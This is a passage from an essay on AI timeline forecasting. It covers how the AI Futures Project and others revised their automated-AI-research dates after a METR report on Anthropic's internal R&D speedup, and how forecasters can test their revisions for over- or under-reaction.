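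The last method starts with thousands of possible futures, discards those that don't match METR's finding, and uses the rest to estimate when SAR arrives. It gives the earliest date because in the typical remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Adding the requirement that AI's speedup was only 1.2x in May made the dates later.

The agreement among the six methods is limited evidence because several use Anthropic's internal figures or METR's analysis of them, and a mistake in that data would affect all of those. The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling could contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

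### Did Kokotajlo really give this a 4% chance?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizing the revision, wrote that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration a chance of about 4%, which is nearly right. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the project's model, run with Kokotajlo's parameters, produced a probability of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026. His was the most aggressive of the project's distributions, so the others implied even lower probabilities. Kokotajlo's own probability may have been higher than the model's.

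Suppose he gave the claim a 4% chance before METR's report and about a 50% chance after it. A coherent forecaster's probability can rise from 4% to 50% at most 8% of the time. If it did so more often, the forecaster's later probabilities would average more than 4%, so the first estimate should have been higher.

So either something fairly unlikely happened or the model's distribution was too narrow. The authors suspected the model and looked for the fault, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions. This makes the new dates less secure, because the February 2027 estimate comes from the same model with the same parameter distributions. Keeping only the runs that match the surprising result doesn't fix the model if it is wrong about what causes that result.

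### The case that the revision was overdue

Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecast after METR's report and was surprised that it surprised so many people. Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting rapid acceleration for months. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published a speedup of at least 1.5x alongside its Claude Opus 5.5 model. He argued that forecasters who made a major update because of the report were probably right to do so, but had made a mistake beforehand.

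Anthropic announced that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that this meant each researcher's effective output had at least doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with him.

Doubling researchers' output doesn't double the speed of progress, because they still need computing power to test their ideas. In a formula that Greenblatt has used,

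$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing power available for research. Doubling labour alone speeds up software progress by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46. A 1.7x speedup would take 2.6 times the labour. So by July there was a public argument for a speedup of nearly 1.5x, though a disputed one.

Forecasters had some reason to wait before revising their dates. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position might claim rapid progress whether or not it was happening. The same claim from METR is stronger evidence. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so forecasters who relied on that report would have had a good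 reason for updating too slowly.

This is a better excuse for a low central estimate in August than for a narrow range. A credible argument for almost 1.5x was already circulating, so giving less than a 4% chance of 1.7x or more by November was too confident.

### The case that it was too large

METR's figure is a noisy estimate, so the weighting rule from the discussion of pace applies to it. A hypothetical forecaster might have expected AI to be speeding up progress by 1.2x, with a 4% chance of 1.7x or more. That is close to the 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

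Her new estimate is about 1.5x if the error in the 1.7x figure is only as large as the confidence interval on Anthropic's index suggests. It is 1.3x if the error is as large as METR's wider range of 1.3x to 3x suggests, treating that range as an 80% interval.

That difference has a huge effect on an extrapolation. Suppose AI's speedup was 1.2x in May, and the part above 1 keeps growing by the same factor every six months:

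| Speedup in November 2026 | Growth in the extra part since May | Speedup in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 3.5-fold | 9.6x |
| 1.5x | 2.5-fold | 4.1x |
| 1.3x | 1.5-fold | 1.7x |

If today's speedup is 1.3x, AI would take another year to reach the 1.7x that METR's figures imply for today. A forecaster who keeps only the simulations that match exactly 1.7x leaves out the uncertainty about today's speedup. However, if she had good reason to distrust her old model, she should have had a wider prior, which would keep her estimate closer to METR's.

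Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. He argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. Using the formula above, he finds that accounting for this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

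You can roughly reproduce his result by hand. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup on a log scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, so AI's extra labour would explain a speedup of only about 1.3x. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but experiments use separate compute.

AI labour can keep improving with each model, but a company can't keep shifting chips from other work to experiments indefinitely. Once it stops, the same gain in labour produces a smaller gain in speed. For a forecast, this limit matters more than whether AI caused the whole speedup. Someone could argue that it did, because Anthropic wouldn't have added the compute if its researchers couldn't use it.

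Naam instead objected that the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He cites data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter time horizons on real work, but he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable detail. His evidence and METR's could both be right if Anthropic is ahead, or if AI can greatly speed up research while still failing at most long tasks on its own. METR's finding that AI mainly assists researchers fits the second explanation.

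The redactions limit what anyone can conclude. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones thinks the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence.

Even people who broadly agree with the revision thought some forecasters had gone too far. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030 and moved around three years earlier, mainly because of one report. Given METR's wide range, a median in 2028 would have been easier to justify from that starting point. Kokotajlo started much closer to 2027, so he needed less evidence to get there.

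### Greenblatt and Cotra in 2026

Greenblatt had lengthened his forecast after GPT-5, and in 2026 he shortened it. He explained for Redwood Research that he had underestimated AI on coding tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. By 2026 he thought it was around 20 times as long, and that well over 100 times was plausible.

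A factor of 20 instead of 4 adds 2.3 doublings, or nine months of progress at four months per doubling. But those nine months apply only to tasks of this kind. Greenblatt thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite. OpenAI's figures for March imply a bigger gap, with a horizon of under an hour on real research when METR measured 12 hours for the best public model.

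He also expected faster progress during 2026. He reasoned that if AI is further along than he had thought, and becomes useful at a lower level of ability, it should already be contributing more to AI research. In November, the AI Futures Project made the same inference from AI's current level to its rate of progress, on a larger scale.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, a reader questioned how much Greenblatt had changed his forecast. With a doubling time of 125 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% success by February 2029, only about six months earlier than in his GPT-5 forecast, but his median date for full automation of AI research had moved about two years earlier. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress and more acceleration from AI.

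Roughly a quarter of his revision came from the benchmark trend. The rest came from his view of what happens on the way to full automation, where there is far less data. METR's November findings support that part of the revision and suggest he should have gone further, since he had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x.

Cotra found her 2026 software forecasts too conservative within weeks of making them, and titled her post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The repeated error is worrying because a forecaster who keeps making the same kind of mistake can predict the direction of her next revision, and so should make it now.

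In November she went further. Mowshowitz reports that, after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Testing for over- and under-reaction

A forecaster's current probability should already reflect every revision she can foresee. If her revisions tend to continue in the same direction, she is reacting too little to each piece of news, and if they tend to reverse, she is reacting too much.

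The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test that measures the size of the revisions as well. Let $p_t$ be a forecaster's probability for some event after $t$ revisions, starting from $p_0$ and ending at $p_T$. For each revision, square the change in her probability and add up the results to get her total movement. Her uncertainty at any time is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is largest at 50% and zero once she is certain. If she follows Bayes' rule and has the right prior,

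$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right]=p_0(1-p_0)-E\left[p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

On average, her total movement equals the reduction in her uncertainty. In the earlier two-world example, the forecaster starts with 30% on the fast world and moves to 63% after a pass or 10% after a miss. Her expected movement and her expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.067.

A forecaster who overreacts to noise moves a lot without becoming much more certain. For example, an invented forecaster gives AGI before 2029 a probability of 50%, then 25% after a slow year, then 40%, 45% and 65% as progress speeds up. This is roughly the pattern of the AI Futures Project's dates. Her movement is

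$$0.25^2+0.15^2+0.05^2+0.20^2=0.1275$$

Her uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.2275, so her beliefs have moved nearly six times as much as you would expect from that reduction.

But you can't conclude that she overreacted, because the same five probabilities can look reasonable or jumpy depending on whether AGI arrives before 2029. If it does and she goes from 65% to 100% in one step, that adds 0.1225 and brings her total to exactly 0.25, the expected total for someone who starts at 50%. If 2029 begins without AGI and she goes from 65% to zero in one step, her total is 0.55, more than twice the expected amount.

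Even then, the rule holds only on average, and a sensible forecaster can have an unusual run of news. You need many forecasts of different events to detect overreaction reliably, but AGI will arrive at most once. The forecasters in this debate also mostly read the same METR results and each other's posts, so if twenty of them revise their dates together after one report, that is closer to one piece of evidence about overreaction than to twenty.

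The directions of the revisions are also inconclusive. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. The reversal looks like overreaction, though three consecutive moves in the same direction look like under-reaction. But even if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

Forecasts that have already resolved are more useful. In 2025, most of the forecasts that missed had expected too much progress. *AI 2027*'s quantitative predictions came true at about 65% of the predicted pace, and GPT-5 fell well short of the eight-hour horizon Greenblatt had considered plausible. In 2026, Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project all expected too little. They each seem to have given too much weight to the previous year's pace, though two years of forecasts are too few to show that this is a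 habit.

A proper test of the revisions would need probabilities for the same target by the same date in every update. The AI Futures Project's headline numbers don't provide these, because they are mostly medians and their target changed from AC to SAR between April and November. A short table in each update giving the chance of AC, SAR and TED-AI by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030 would let readers calculate how much the forecasts had changed.
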